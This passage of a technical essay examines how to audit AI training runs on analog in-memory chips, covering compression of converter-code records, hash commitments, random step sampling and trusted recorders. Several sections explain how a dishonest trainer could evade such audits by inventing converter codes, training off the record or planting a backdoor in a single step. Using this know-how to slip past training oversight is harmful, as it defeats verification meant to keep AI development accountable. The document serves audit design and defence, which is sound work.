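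Converters use up to 60% of the energy in current analog chips, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025). When electrical noise limits a converter's resolution, each additional bit quadruples its energy use. Designers therefore already want shorter codes, which also make the record smaller.

### Fewer bits per code

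How far a designer can lower the resolution depends on the network. Wu and colleagues tested a small text model with eight blocks, using a variant of their design with fixed converter ranges. Reducing both kinds of converter from 9 bits to 6 raised the final loss from 2.125 to 2.178. In this model, 6-bit codes would therefore shrink the record by a third while slightly reducing quality. The loss rose to 2.380 at 4 bits and 2.855 at 3 bits. In a separate test with a smaller model, the loss was more sensitive to the ADCs than to the DACs, especially in the forward pass.

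*SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) varies the resolution within a network. It estimates how strongly rounding in each output channel would affect the loss, groups channels of similar sensitivity in the same array, and gives the most sensitive groups more bits. It tests this on models that have already been trained. The sensitivities change during training, so the record would also have to contain each change of resolution.

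A trainer can shorten the record without changing the converters, because some codes occur much more often than others. Chen and colleagues explain that when an array adds N independent products, the largest possible sum grows in proportion to N, but the typical spread grows only with √N. Most readings therefore fall in a narrow band around the middle of the range.

*Entropy coding* takes advantage of this by giving frequent codes short descriptions and rare codes long ones. The average length can come close to the entropy, which is the smallest number of bits per code that preserves all the information. For readings with a Gaussian distribution and a standard deviation of σ converter steps, the entropy is about

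2.05 + log₂ σ bits,

provided that σ is at least about 1.

Wu and colleagues' design scales each input so that its largest entry is 1. If the 768 entries are Gaussian, their standard deviation is then about 0.3. The converter's range in each direction is six times the spread that inputs with a standard deviation of 1 would produce, so the actual outputs have a standard deviation of about 5% of that range, or 13 steps, and an entropy of about 5.7 bits. Entropy coding would shrink the small model's record from 554 TB to about 350 TB. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian and change during training, so the saving could differ. The chip would also need an encoder that keeps up with the converters.

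### Letting the auditor supply the rest

Much of the remaining information is the result of the multiplication, which an auditor who knows the weights can calculate. The only part the auditor cannot calculate is the noise. If the auditor knew the noise-free signal exactly, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one converter step would leave 2.05 bits per code to record. The simulator that Wu and colleagues use has a default output noise of 0.5% of the converter's limit, or about 1.3 steps at 9 bits, which would leave 2.4 bits per code.

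The trainer can benefit from the auditor's prediction without knowing it. In 1973, David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved that if a receiver already has one of two correlated sequences, the sender can describe the other with as few bits as if the sender had both. The theorem applies to long sequences whose statistical relationship is known, and it allows a small probability of error.

A simple way to get part of this saving is to record only the lowest bits of each code. Suppose the code is 203 and the trainer keeps the lowest four bits, which give 11, the remainder when 203 is divided by 16. The auditor calculates the product and predicts 198.6. The nearest codes with remainder 11 are 187, 203 and 219, so the auditor chooses 203, the closest of them. This works as long as the prediction is off by less than 8 steps.

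If the noise is one step and the predictions are otherwise perfect, keeping only the lowest three bits of each code would give a wrong result about once in 9,000 codes. Keeping four bits would give only a few wrong results in the roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ codes of the small run, and would shrink the record to about 250 TB. The chip would need no encoder, because it only drops the upper bits.

The auditor has to decode during the replay, because the correct outputs of one layer are needed to predict those of the next. A single wrong code would spoil the predictions that follow. With a hash of the complete codes for each product, the auditor could detect such an error immediately and try the neighbouring candidates.

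How much the method saves depends on how accurately the auditor knows the weights. In the lithium cells that Wu and colleagues simulate, a typical weight at the start of training is about 167 pulses away from zero. In the earlier example, random variation moved a weight that received 1,000 pulses by about 9.5 pulses, or 6% of a typical weight. If all weights had independent errors of that size, the record would need about 2.6 bits per code instead of 2.4. A 10% imbalance between upward and downward pulses moved the weight by 50 pulses, or 30% of a typical weight. Errors of that size would raise the requirement to about 4.1 bits. Once the errors are as large as the weights, the prediction saves nothing over ordinary entropy coding.

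Analog designs that keep their weights in digital memory are better suited to this method. Chen and colleagues describe chips that store weight bits in ordinary memory cells and add the products as charge on metal capacitors. Manufacturers can make these capacitors very precisely, so analog noise is much lower than in resistive arrays. The auditor can also know every weight bit exactly. But Le Gallo and colleagues note that the memory cells in these chips take up much more space, so existing chips must load the weights of larger networks from outside.

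The auditor must also perform every forward and backward multiplication digitally, which is two-thirds of the computation in digital training. The method therefore suits an auditor who replays only a few sampled steps, not one who wants to replay the whole run with little computation. But the prediction does limit how far a reconstructed code can be from the digital product.

For the large run, noise limits the saving, because adding 64 noisy codes also adds their noise. The next table assumes that every partial sum has a spread of 13 steps and noise of 1.3 steps, and that the auditor knows the weights exactly wherever the prediction is used.

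| Record of a run with 10²⁵ operations | Average bits per value | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every partial sum | 9 | 15 zettabytes |
| Exact totals | 15.4 | 260 exabytes |
| Exact totals, entropy-coded | 8.9 | 150 exabytes |
| Exact totals, coded for an auditor who predicts them | 5.6 | 95 exabytes |
| Totals rounded to steps eight times as wide, coded for the same auditor | 2.6 | 44 exabytes |

The last row requires the machine itself to use the rounded totals in all later steps. Otherwise the replay would lack digits that affected the run. This record is 340 times smaller than the full set of partial sums, but storing it on hard disks would still cost about $900 million.

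### Analog arithmetic with few errors

If noise almost never changed a result, the trainer could record only the results it did change. The rounding log is the extreme case, since only about one value in four million needed a correction.

Shrinking the record by reducing an ordinary converter's noise takes a lot of energy. By the rule that each extra bit quadruples the energy, cutting the noise from 1 step to 0.01 steps would take 10,000 times as much. Noise would still change about 0.8% of the codes, because some signals always lie close to a boundary between two codes.

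A better approach is to keep signals away from the boundaries. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers, the product can take only certain values, and the designer can place each value in the middle of a converter step. Kavishwar and Shanbhag analyse this for products of binary numbers. One of their examples adds 128 products, and the possible sums lie ten noise standard deviations apart. If the converter had a separate code for each sum, noise would change one reading in 1.7 million. If the signals were instead spread evenly over the steps, the same noise would change 8% of readings.

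They use the alignment mainly to save energy. For 256 binary products, their method for setting the converter's range needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and was more accurate. An auditor would instead accept higher energy use to get enough bits to distinguish all sums.

Larger numbers make this costly. Earlier designers called a separate converter level for every possible result the *full precision guarantee*. Xiao and colleagues give the required resolution as

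B = B_W + B_in + log₂ N

for weights of B_W bits, inputs of B_in bits and N inputs, when both numbers have more than one bit. With 8-bit weights, 8-bit inputs and 256 array inputs, the converter would need 24 bits.

Designers avoid such converters by *slicing*, which splits the numbers into groups of a few bits, multiplies the groups separately and combines the results digitally. Splitting 8-bit weights and inputs into single bits takes 64 binary products. If these had the error rate of the 128-input example, the small model's run would produce about 175 billion wrong readings. A list of them would take up about half a terabyte, compared with 554 TB for the full record. But the trainer would have to know which readings were wrong to write the list, and checking each one against an exact digital product would defeat the purpose of the analog core.

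Xiao and colleagues calculated how much energy and chip area such precision requires in a design based on flash memory. Their most efficient design stores whole weights and reads 1,152 inputs at a time through an 8-bit converter, although the exact result would need 26 bits. It uses 8.4 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation. A design that nearly meets the guarantee uses 902 femtojoules, 107 times as much, and takes up 46 times the area. It needs four times as many weight slices, eight times as many conversions per input and 16 times as many arrays.

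That design would still not be exact, because the guarantee covers only rounding in the converter. Errors in the programmed cells can add up to more than one step. In the simulation, they lowered the precise design's image-recognition accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the efficient design, which represents negative weights more robustly.

Recording the efficient design's codes on flash would take 2,000 picojoules per 2,304 operations, or about 870 femtojoules per operation. The near-exact design uses almost the same amount of extra energy, so choosing it to avoid recording would not save energy. It could even need both the extra energy and a larger record, because it produces 512 times as many codes per operation as the efficient design. A trainer who cannot find its errors would have to record all of those codes or trust the digital circuits that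 combine them.

Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues warn in their review, *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, that slicing amplifies noise, because the machine multiplies the results of the upper slices by large powers of two. In their example with 16-bit numbers, 1-bit slices amplify errors by a factor of up to 65,535, and 8-bit slices by only 129.

Another route is the *residue number system*, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several numbers, no two of which share a common factor. Dividing by 7, 8 and 9 gives every number from 0 to 503 a unique set of remainders, which for 203 is 0, 3 and 5. The machine computes each remainder separately, and the Chinese remainder theorem recovers the exact result. The remainders are small enough for low-resolution converters to read, but only if the circuit takes the remainder before conversion. Otherwise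 the converter would have to read the sum of 256 products, which is too large for it.

A small error in one remainder can cause a large error in the result. If noise changes the last remainder from 5 to 6, the formula gives 483 instead of 203. Error-correcting codes address this by adding redundant information. With a fourth remainder, after division by 11, the same misreading would give 4,515. Valid results never exceed 503, so the machine can detect the error and read again. Further remainders would let it correct a single error without a second reading.

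If such corrections worked reliably, an auditor could repeat the products on a digital computer and get the same bits, as with digital training, and would need no converter record for them. But the weights would also have to be exact whole numbers, which rules out the open-loop writing of Wu and colleagues.

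## Can the trainer commit to the record instead of handing it over?

A hash usually takes 32 bytes, however much data it covers. The 124-million-parameter model of Wu and colleagues trained for 5,028 steps, and its converter record would take 554 TB. With one hash per step, the trainer could commit to the whole record in 161 kilobytes and later reveal only the steps the auditor requests. The auditor then receives and reads little, but the trainer must still have the codes when the request arrives. As before, sizes, costs and probabilities without a named source are illustrative calculations.

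### The protocol

Digital audit schemes already have most of the necessary parts. In *OVIG*, for instance, the trainer publishes only Merkle roots and keeps the data and checkpoints. Adapted to an analog machine, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Before training, both sides agree on the data, the software and the settings, and the trainer commits to them.
2. During step i, the machine hashes the converter codes. At the end of the step, the trainer computes a leaf ℓᵢ that ties the codes to everything else the replay needs.
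3. The trainer adds the leaf to a Merkle tree and sends the auditor the signed root.
4. A random number that neither side could predict then determines which steps the auditor checks.
5. The trainer opens these steps by revealing the codes, the data batch, the digital state before and after, and the hashes that link them to the root.
6. The auditor checks the hashes, loads the starting state, replays the digital work with the recorded codes, and compares every result with the committed one.

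The leaf could be

ℓᵢ = H( i ‖ σ ‖ Dᵢ ‖ Sᵢ₋₁ ‖ Kᵢ ‖ Sᵢ ).

Here σ is a hash of the settings and Dᵢ is a hash of the data batch. Sᵢ₋₁ and Sᵢ are hashes of the digital state before and after the step, including the optimizer, the update buffer and the pulse counts. Kᵢ is the root of a smaller tree over the step's converter codes. The trainer mixes a secret random number into each of these hashes. This matters most for the batch, which may be public text that an auditor could guess.

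Leaving an ingredient out of the record creates a loophole. In tests of a small version of *ReplayAudit*, a trainer could swap the base model when the record omitted the settings, and use undeclared data when it omitted the batch. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in its own scheme for checking scientists' training runs, where a trainer could commit to segments of one run and submit the model from another. The auditor can prevent this by comparing the end of each segment with the start of the next, which requires only the hashes. On an analog machine, the comparison covers the buffer and the optimizer but not the conductances, which have no digital value to hash.

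The random number can come from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. In the full design of *ReplayAudit*, the auditor combines the first number published after the commitment with the final hash of the record. The trainer must not be able to prepare several commitments and use the one with the most convenient draw. The audit also needs a rule for abandoned runs, because a trainer could otherwise restart whenever the draw picks a false step. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) allows one registered attempt per run and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

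Committing adds little training time on digital hardware. In *ReplayAudit*, hashing the state lengthened a training step by at most 0.74%, and the commitments and checkpoints added at most another 0.20%. An analog machine would also have to hash the codes, which takes little energy compared with storing them.

### Lost codes cannot be regenerated

Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for every step of their digital run but a checkpoint only every 100 steps. To examine step 4,050, anyone can load the checkpoint from step 4,000 and rerun 50 steps, which reproduces every intermediate value bit for bit. The trainer could therefore discard those values.

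Cankaya states that, in general, a trainer who commits to network data with a hash must be able to either reproduce the data or retrieve it from storage. Converter codes must be stored, because repeating the step on the array gives different codes. If the original codes no longer exist, the hash still proves that the trainer committed to something, but the auditor has nothing to replay.

This makes ordinary data loss a serious problem, because an analog trainer whose disk fails cannot regenerate the file as a digital trainer can. In Cankaya's system, a trainer who cannot produce the requested data fails the check. That is harsh on an honest trainer with a broken disk, but a more lenient rule would let a dishonest one claim to have lost the data for any false step that the auditor draws. An analog trainer would need to keep spare copies of the codes at least until the auditor has drawn and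 checked the steps.

Deleting the undrawn codes also rules out two kinds of follow-up investigation for those steps. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that an auditor who notices something suspicious could start with the latest segment and work backwards. Cankaya wants to keep old records so that auditors can examine them again with better software.

### How long must the trainer keep the codes?

If a chip produces R bytes of codes per second and the trainer keeps them for T seconds, the storage needed is R × T bytes. At the peak rate of IBM's HERMES chip, 123 GB per second with 8-bit codes, storing one day of codes takes 123 GB × 86,400, or about 10.6 petabytes per chip. At $20 per terabyte, the disks cost about $213,000.

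Keeping 72 hours of converter outputs would take 32 PB per chip. That retention period is realistic for some computer records. Cankaya mentions a US rule, withdrawn in May 2026, that required federal civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours.

Much shorter windows are cheaper but can wear out flash drives quickly. The trainer needs 13 of the drives assumed earlier just to write fast enough, and together they hold the last 53 minutes of codes. The machine would overwrite them about 27 times a day, so drives rated for one overwrite a day over five years would wear out in a little over two months. A ten-second window takes 1.2 TB, which fits in the working memory of a large server and avoids the wear.

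The trainer has to keep all codes only until the auditor draws the segments to check, so how much it stores depends largely on when that happens. In *ReplayAudit*, the auditor draws once, after the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues publish a root after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and the trainer then keeps only the drawn segments. In their tests on networks with up to 500,000 parameters, this reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Liu and Sharma decide after every step whether to check it.

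The table below shows the storage each of the three schedules would need for the small language model, with 300 drawn steps of 110 GB each. The middle row assumes 25 equal parts, the number of epochs in the *SciCheck* tests.

| Time of the draw | Codes waiting for a draw | Codes of drawn steps |
|---|---|---|
| After the whole run | 554 TB | Already included |
| After each of 25 parts | 22 TB | Up to 33 TB |
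| After every step | 0.11 TB | Up to 33 TB |

Until the draw, the trainer must also keep the digital state from the start of each step. With three 32-bit numbers per weight, this state takes about 1.5 GB per step, much less than the codes.

In a long run, the drawn steps can take up more space than the waiting ones. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and has 100,000 steps. Each step then takes 86 seconds and produces 10.6 TB of codes per chip, so 300 drawn steps take up 3.2 PB per chip if the trainer keeps them all until the end. If the auditor instead checks each drawn step within a day, the trainer stores only about three at a time, which take up 32 TB.

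### How many steps should the auditor open?

An auditor who checks k = 300 random steps has about a 95% chance of finding a false one if a fraction f = 1% of the steps is false, by the earlier sampling formula, 1 − (1 − f)^k. According to Cankaya's table, 300 checks would find a false step only 26% of the time if 0.1% of the steps were false, and the auditor would need 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. In the small model's run, 3,000 checks would cover 60% of all steps, so the trainer would have to keep more than half of the record.

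The auditor can run more checks if each one covers a smaller unit and so needs less data. A training step of the small model has 491,520 tokens, which could be 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the machine adds the sequences' contributions to the weight gradient in a fixed order, the trainer can commit to the running total after each one. The auditor can then replay a single sequence and check that it changes the total by the right amount. The codes and the two totals for each check take about 1.2 GB, so 300 checks need about 370 GB instead of 33 TB. The auditor has to sample the optimizer's update and the pulses separately because they do not belong to any sequence. Otherwise a trainer could process every sequence honestly and falsify only the update.

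Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula with runs in which the trainer had skipped part of the training. When 30% of a run was fabricated and the auditor checked ten segments, at most 3% of such runs should have passed according to the formula, and 2 to 4% did. When 10% was fabricated, the limit was 35%, and 31 to 49% passed, depending on the network. Most of the excess was due to chance in which segments the auditor drew. But in one case the auditor drew a partly fabricated segment and still accepted it, because the tolerance for differences between graphics processors was too loose. A replay from recorded codes needs no tolerance and would have rejected the segment.

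They also found a weakness in drawing a fixed number k of segments during the run. After the last draw, the trainer knows that no more checks will follow and can fabricate the rest of the run. They fix this by drawing each segment independently with the same probability. In the small model's run, a probability of 6% per step gives about 300 checks, and the trainer never knows whether another will come. If 50 steps are false, the chance that none of them is drawn is 0.94^50, or 4.5%.

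A single false step would escape detection 94% of the time. One skipped update among thousands barely changes a model, so this is often harmless, but not when one step is enough for the trainer's purpose, such as loading weights from an undeclared run or planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Every later step would then replay correctly from the altered state. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend spot checks mainly where a violation has to recur and a single instance does little harm. Otherwise, they suggest always checking the moments when a fault could have lasting effects. On an analog machine, these would include the first programming of the array, every recalibration, and the final readout of the weights.

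The auditor can also concentrate on unusual steps. *ReplayAudit* ranks steps by the change in loss and the size of the weight updates, and assigns most checks to the top 15%. The experimenters used known cheats to calculate how many checks would give a 90% chance of checking a false step. Compared with uniform sampling, the ranking reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate. When the trainer had skipped updates, the ranking missed all the false steps, and the audit took 38% longer. An analog trainer could report the number of pulses in each step as a similar signal. But the trainer supplies these figures, so some checks must remain random.

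### Choosing the steps before recording them

Another option is to choose the steps first and record only those. Recording 6% of steps reduces the average data rate from 123 to about 7 GB per second, and the energy for moving and storing codes falls in proportion.

The trainer can operate the recorder if the steps to check are chosen after the commitment, because the hash has already fixed the codes. If the steps are chosen first, a trainer who learns the choice can behave honestly in those steps and cheat in the others. In that case, the trainer must be unable to predict the choice, and someone else must control the recorder. The recorder could use a secret key and the step number to decide whether to record each step. If the auditor reveals the key after the run, both sides can check that the recorder followed it.

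The recorder must also look the same from outside whether or not it is recording. If recording used extra power or created extra traffic, the trainer could tell during a step whether it was being recorded, and wait for an unrecorded step to apply a false update.

Choosing whole steps does not reduce the peak load. The link must still carry 123 GB per second during a chosen step, and slowing the chip down would reveal the choice. It would be better to choose individual sequences, so that a few are nearly always being recorded. The link could then be slower, and adding filler to keep the data stream constant would also hide the choice.

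A compromise is to hash every code on the chip but store only a few. The draw can then come after the commitment, provided the chip can hold the codes until then. At 123 GB per second, 100 MB of spare memory fills in less than a millisecond, so the chip can't wait for a public random number. It would have to make the draw itself, using a secret key and the hash. If the formula were public, the trainer could keep changing the secret number mixed into the hash until the step wasn't drawn. With a 6% chance of being drawn, the first try would usually succeed.

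### Network taps in Cankaya's system

Cankaya's system overview is a working draft. The system is meant for an agreement between rival states and designed to work with existing AI hardware. Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers. They hash it in small groups of packets, using fixed circuits that do not interpret the contents. Only the hashes leave the site, through an optical fibre that splits in two so that the trainer sees exactly what the auditor receives. The trainer can then recompute the hashes to confirm that the taps have leaked nothing.

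The trainer keeps the traffic and a list of what each range of hashes contains. When the auditor picks some hashes at random, the trainer loads the matching data into an isolated group of computers at the trainer's site. These computers reassemble the files, repeat the claimed computation and compare the results. If they cannot reproduce the committed output, the two sides investigate, since the cause may be a false description or a technical fault. If the computers' results differ from one another, they release no result and the discrepancy is investigated.

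The taps would miss nearly everything in a converter record because they sit at the edge of a group of servers, where they capture text, files and commands. Cankaya acknowledges that training is harder to monitor than the use of a finished model, because the revealing traffic runs between the chips at very high speed. One proposed remedy is to split the light in these internal cables and examine random portions, a form of selective recording. It is not yet known whether this works at the speeds of current cables.

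Converter codes might not leave the chip. On Le Gallo and colleagues' HERMES chip, the raw codes stay inside each core. A chip could send a copy to an outside tap, but at the peak rate the copy would need about ten 100-gigabit links per chip. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Adding that many links to every chip would make those limits hard to meet.

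Hashing the codes on the chip would avoid the traffic, but Cankaya requires a system that needs no new chips and doesn't depend on a chip that both sides have to trust. According to the overview, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. With either method, the codes still come from the trainer's hardware, and the hash commits the trainer to them whether or not they are true.

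Future chips may also produce fewer codes to hash. Ulmann and colleagues explain that converters can use more energy and space than the analog computation itself, which favours designs that digitise only the final output.

### Training Witnesses

In Liu and Sharma's system, a protected program on the trainer's own machine checks the training as it runs. At every step, the program records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer before and after the step. Only after recording these, it uses a secret key to compute whether to check the step. If so, it repeats the step from its starting state and compares the results. The auditor receives a chain of small signed records and doesn't need to see the training method.

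Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the product, called a sketch. If the random matrix has l columns, a trainer who edits l or fewer weights in a row will change the sketch, which exposes the edit. Each check also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, which is more likely to expose edits that affect many weights.

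Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, checking 1% of the steps. On a 2-billion-parameter model split across two graphics processors, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected harmful amounts of undeclared training data almost every time. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker in the worst case, because a carefully chosen change to a single row can leave the sketch unchanged and the direct comparison covers only one of the model's weights. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot extract or alter the protected program's disguised code.

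An analog version would need changes because the sketch requires digital weights. The array could do the multiplication, but noise would change the result and therefore the hash. The program could instead sketch the update buffer and a running total of the commanded weights, which would take extra digital memory.

The check must also treat the converter codes as inputs to the step, because the proof assumes that a step always gives the same output for the same inputs. The program would then repeat only the digital work and would not fire the pulses again, because that would change the weights a second time.

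The low memory overhead would not carry over either. The machine would have to hold a full step's codes until the draw. For the small language model, that is 110 GB, more than 70 times its digital state. Liu and Sharma save effort on digital hardware by copying the optimizer's state only every few steps. To recover a step in between, the program repeats the training from the last copy. By their formula, if 1% of steps are checked and making a copy takes as much effort as repeating a step, the best interval is about 14 steps. To use this method, an analog machine would have to keep the codes of all 14 steps, about 1.5 TB.

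### What does an opened step reveal?

Opening a step reveals one batch of training data and much about the model. The replay gives the auditor the inputs and outputs of every analog product. A matrix in the small language model has at most 3,072 inputs, and one step provides 491,520 pairs of inputs and outputs for it, so the auditor could estimate the weights by ordinary regression despite the noise. Opening only a few short sequences would reveal less.

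In *ReplayAudit*, the customer who ordered the training may see all this. If the trainer wants to keep the model secret, the replay has to run somewhere that releases only the verdict. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. The customer repeats blocks of the training inside it and compares the results with the recorded hashes. Each block depends only on the values at its boundaries, so many environments can work in parallel. Converter codes would make the training easier to divide, because they supply the output of every analog product and the auditor can replay the digital work between products separately.

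Cankaya rejects such environments for agreements between states, because each side would have to trust a manufacturer to resist its own government and foreign ones. The isolated computers in the system overview come from at least three sources: one the trainer trusts, one the auditor trusts, and a third party. Their outputs must agree before any result leaves the room. Fast but untrusted processors can do the heavy computing as long as they never receive the answer they are meant to confirm. In an analog audit, they would receive the data, the starting state and the codes, but not the committed pulse counts or the final buffer.

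Even a pass-or-fail result can leak information, since a malicious device can fail on purpose to signal one bit. Cankaya therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* would avoid the need for a secure room, because they let a trainer prove that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. They are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. A proof that accepts the converter codes as given would not have to cover the forward and backward products, but it would still have to cover the weight gradient, about a third of the arithmetic in a training step, and reproduce the machine's digital rounding exactly.

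## What does a successful replay prove if the analog core is unchecked?

Commitments, isolated computers and zero-knowledge proofs can help show that the trainer did the digital work correctly with the recorded codes, but they do not show where the codes came from. The examples and counts that follow are illustrative calculations unless a source is named.

### Why free codes allow a wide range of updates

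The argument has four premises:

1. The auditor takes every converter code from the record and compares it with nothing else.
2. The weight gradient depends only on a layer's inputs x and error signals δ, not on the weights.
3. In most layers, x comes from the forward codes of the layer below, and δ comes from the backward codes of the layer above.
4. A trainer who controls the recorder can write any codes.

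If the analog core is unchecked, a trainer can choose x and δ, and through them the gradient, the update and the pulses. A passed replay therefore shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but not that the claimed weights and data produced the readings.

Suppose a layer in the middle of a network has two inputs and two outputs. As in the earlier example, the converter's step is 0.125, the learning rate is 0.1, and one pulse changes a weight by 0.01. The trainer wants to raise only the weight between the second input and the first output, by 0.05. The trainer can do this with one token by recording the codes 0 and 8 below the layer and −4 and 0 above it. If the nonlinear functions pass these signals unchanged, the auditor gets x = (0, 1) and δ = (−0.5, 0). Their product δxᵀ is −0.5 at the chosen weight and zero everywhere else, so the replay correctly computes five upward pulses for that weight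 and none for the others.

With more tokens, the trainer can add up such patterns. A matrix with 768 rows and columns needs at most 768 of them. A training step of the small language model has 491,520 tokens, 640 times as many.

Finding codes that produce a chosen update is harder in a real network, because normalisation fixes the length of many input vectors, attention mixes the tokens, and each code affects the gradients of several layers. The trainer would have to search for suitable codes numerically, but would have many to adjust: one step of the small model has about 98 billion codes, or roughly 790 for every weight. This count does not prove that the trainer could produce every update, and how closely a trainer could match a chosen update in a full-size model is an open question.

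Requiring a bit-for-bit match does not help detect invented converter codes. The trainer computes the digital steps from those codes, so every bit matches, even if the resulting update only roughly resembles the one the trainer wanted.

The same problem affects the security proof of Liu and Sharma. They call a transition invalid if the new weights and optimizer state differ from f(θ, s, d), where f is the agreed training step, θ the old weights, s the old optimizer state and d the data. They prove an upper bound on the probability that a run with k invalid transitions passes. On an analog machine, the step also depends on the converter codes. If nobody can check the codes, a transition is valid if any set of codes would produce it. The bound still holds, but a trainer may be able to cheat without making any invalid transitions.

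### Training off the record

A trainer can also mislead the auditor without faking any of the recorded codes. The trainer could pause the recorder, save the digital buffer and optimizer state, train the array on undeclared data, then restore the saved state and resume recording. The replay would still succeed because it never uses the array's conductances. On a digital machine, the undeclared training would cause a mismatch between the hash of the weights at the end of one step and the hash at the start of the next.

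The later codes contain evidence of this because they come from weights that the recorded pulses did not produce, but a replay alone does not use that evidence.

### What still binds the trainer

In an image network, the first crossbar receives the pixels, so the declared data fix the inputs in the first layer's gradient and a trainer can choose only the error signals. If a pixel is zero in every image of the batch, the gradient is zero for every weight attached to it. The phase-change network of Nandakumar and colleagues learned from one image at a time, and its first layer had 785 inputs and 250 outputs, which makes 196,250 weights. Each gradient for these weights had to consist of 250 scaled copies of the image, one per output, so a trainer could have chosen only the 250 scaling factors.

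*DAGER* (2024), a paper on reconstructing private text from gradients, shows that a gradient's *rank*, the number of independent patterns δxᵀ needed to build it, is at most the number of tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs, and the error signals are independent of one another, the gradient spans the same space as the layer's inputs. An unrelated vector almost never lies in that space, so the method can test candidate words against it and recover complete batches of up to 128 texts. For an auditor, this means the first-layer gradient of a small batch must fit the declared data, even if the trainer invented all the error signals.

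However, this limits only one gradient at a time, so over many steps the trainer can build up patterns that no single step would allow. In Wu and colleagues' language models, the limit does not restrict even a single step, because the batch has far more tokens than the layers have inputs.

The data also constrain the first layer less in these models, because the numbers that represent each token are converter codes. If the token table were kept in digital memory, the auditor could compute those numbers from the data. The same table is also the output layer, so the auditor could recompute the model's next-token scores instead of taking them from the record. This would give up part of the benefit of analog hardware, because the table holds 38.6 million of the largest model's 123.6 million weights. However, a digital table might improve the model. In a small test by Wu and colleagues, the final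 loss was 0.09 lower with a digital table than with an analog one.

The recorded scores and the data determine the error signal at the output. With the usual loss for language models, the error for each possible next token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. The trainer can invent scores that make these errors large or small, but only the token declared correct can have a negative error.

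This restriction ends at the output layer, where the trainer can again choose the backward codes freely. A trainer who recorded zero for all of them would get a zero gradient throughout the model's 12 blocks. The replay would succeed even though most of the model never changed, and the loss computed from the invented scores could still fall steadily.

The agreed hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, limit how fast a trainer can move the weights. The optimizer that Wu and colleagues use divides each weight's average gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight moves by little more than the learning rate per step, however large the recorded errors are. At the highest learning rate, 0.0006, it takes about 33 steps to move a weight by 0.02, a typical starting value in the largest model. The run has 5,028 steps, so a dishonest trainer could still change the weights substantially.

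### Why digital replay is better evidence about data

On a digital machine, a trainer who wants to claim they used data they didn't train on must find a different batch that leads to nearly the same weights, which is called *data forging*. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of existing attacks with the differences between honest reruns of the same training. The attacks' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor with a sensible tolerance would notice them.

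Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches can give exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, finding such batches means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. But a forger needs a solution made of valid data, such as pixel values between 0 and 255. The researchers conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

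A trainer who can choose the converter codes freely can avoid this problem by keeping the declared batch and changing the codes until they give the desired update.

### How much freedom does the rounding log give?

The auditor also copies rounding choices from the trainer's log in the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, who analyse how a dishonest trainer could exploit this. They assume the trainer knows in advance which GPU the auditor will use. The trainer can then find the n places where the auditor's result will be close to a rounding boundary, work out the 2ⁿ models the different choices would produce, and pick one with a desired property. With 21 such places, the average in their GPT-2 experiment, the trainer can choose from about two million models in a single step.

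They argue that a trainer could not use manipulated rounding to plant an arbitrary property, such as a specific backdoor, because every model it can produce still comes from the agreed data and settings. An unusually large number of corrections would also reveal an attack. They compared ten pairs of models to see how much rounding differences matter. Models trained on different GPUs had weights 1.1 apart on average, and models trained with the data in a different order had weights 133 apart. The distances between the models' outputs were 0.26 and 5.3, respectively. A client who would accept any order of the data is therefore unlikely to reject a model because of manipulated rounding.

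The measured distances come from accidental differences. A trainer who deliberately chooses each direction might achieve more, but Srivastava and colleagues do not determine which properties a trainer could obtain this way.

The paper's analysis also assumes that the auditor copies a direction only near a rounding boundary, but the correction rule does not check this. As written, the auditor rounds up wherever the log contains "up", so a trainer could also shift values far from any boundary. The auditor can prevent this by ignoring entries for those values. The method already requires an upper bound on how far two GPUs can differ, so the auditor can identify these entries.

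An analog trainer has far more freedom than the GPT-2 trainer, whose 21 choices between adjacent values amount to 21 bits per step. The converter codes of a similar analog model amount to 918 million bits for the same number of tokens. The auditor also cannot count suspicious corrections, because a replay produces no independent value to correct.

On digital hardware, the auditor can remove even this small freedom by calculating the rounding, as Badash and colleagues and Cankaya do. Cankaya notes that when rounding errors can't be verified, statistical checks can limit how much information an operator hides in them but can't entirely rule out that some is hidden. An auditor of converter codes can at best hope for such a limit.

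### Trusting the recorder and checking the core

An auditor can strengthen a replay by using a trusted recorder, checking the analog core, or both. A trusted recorder logs every input to the core, every converter code and every pulse, and the trainer cannot manipulate it or switch it off. To check the core, the auditor compares the codes with what the claimed weights should have produced, allowing for noise. The table shows what a successful replay of all steps supports in each case.

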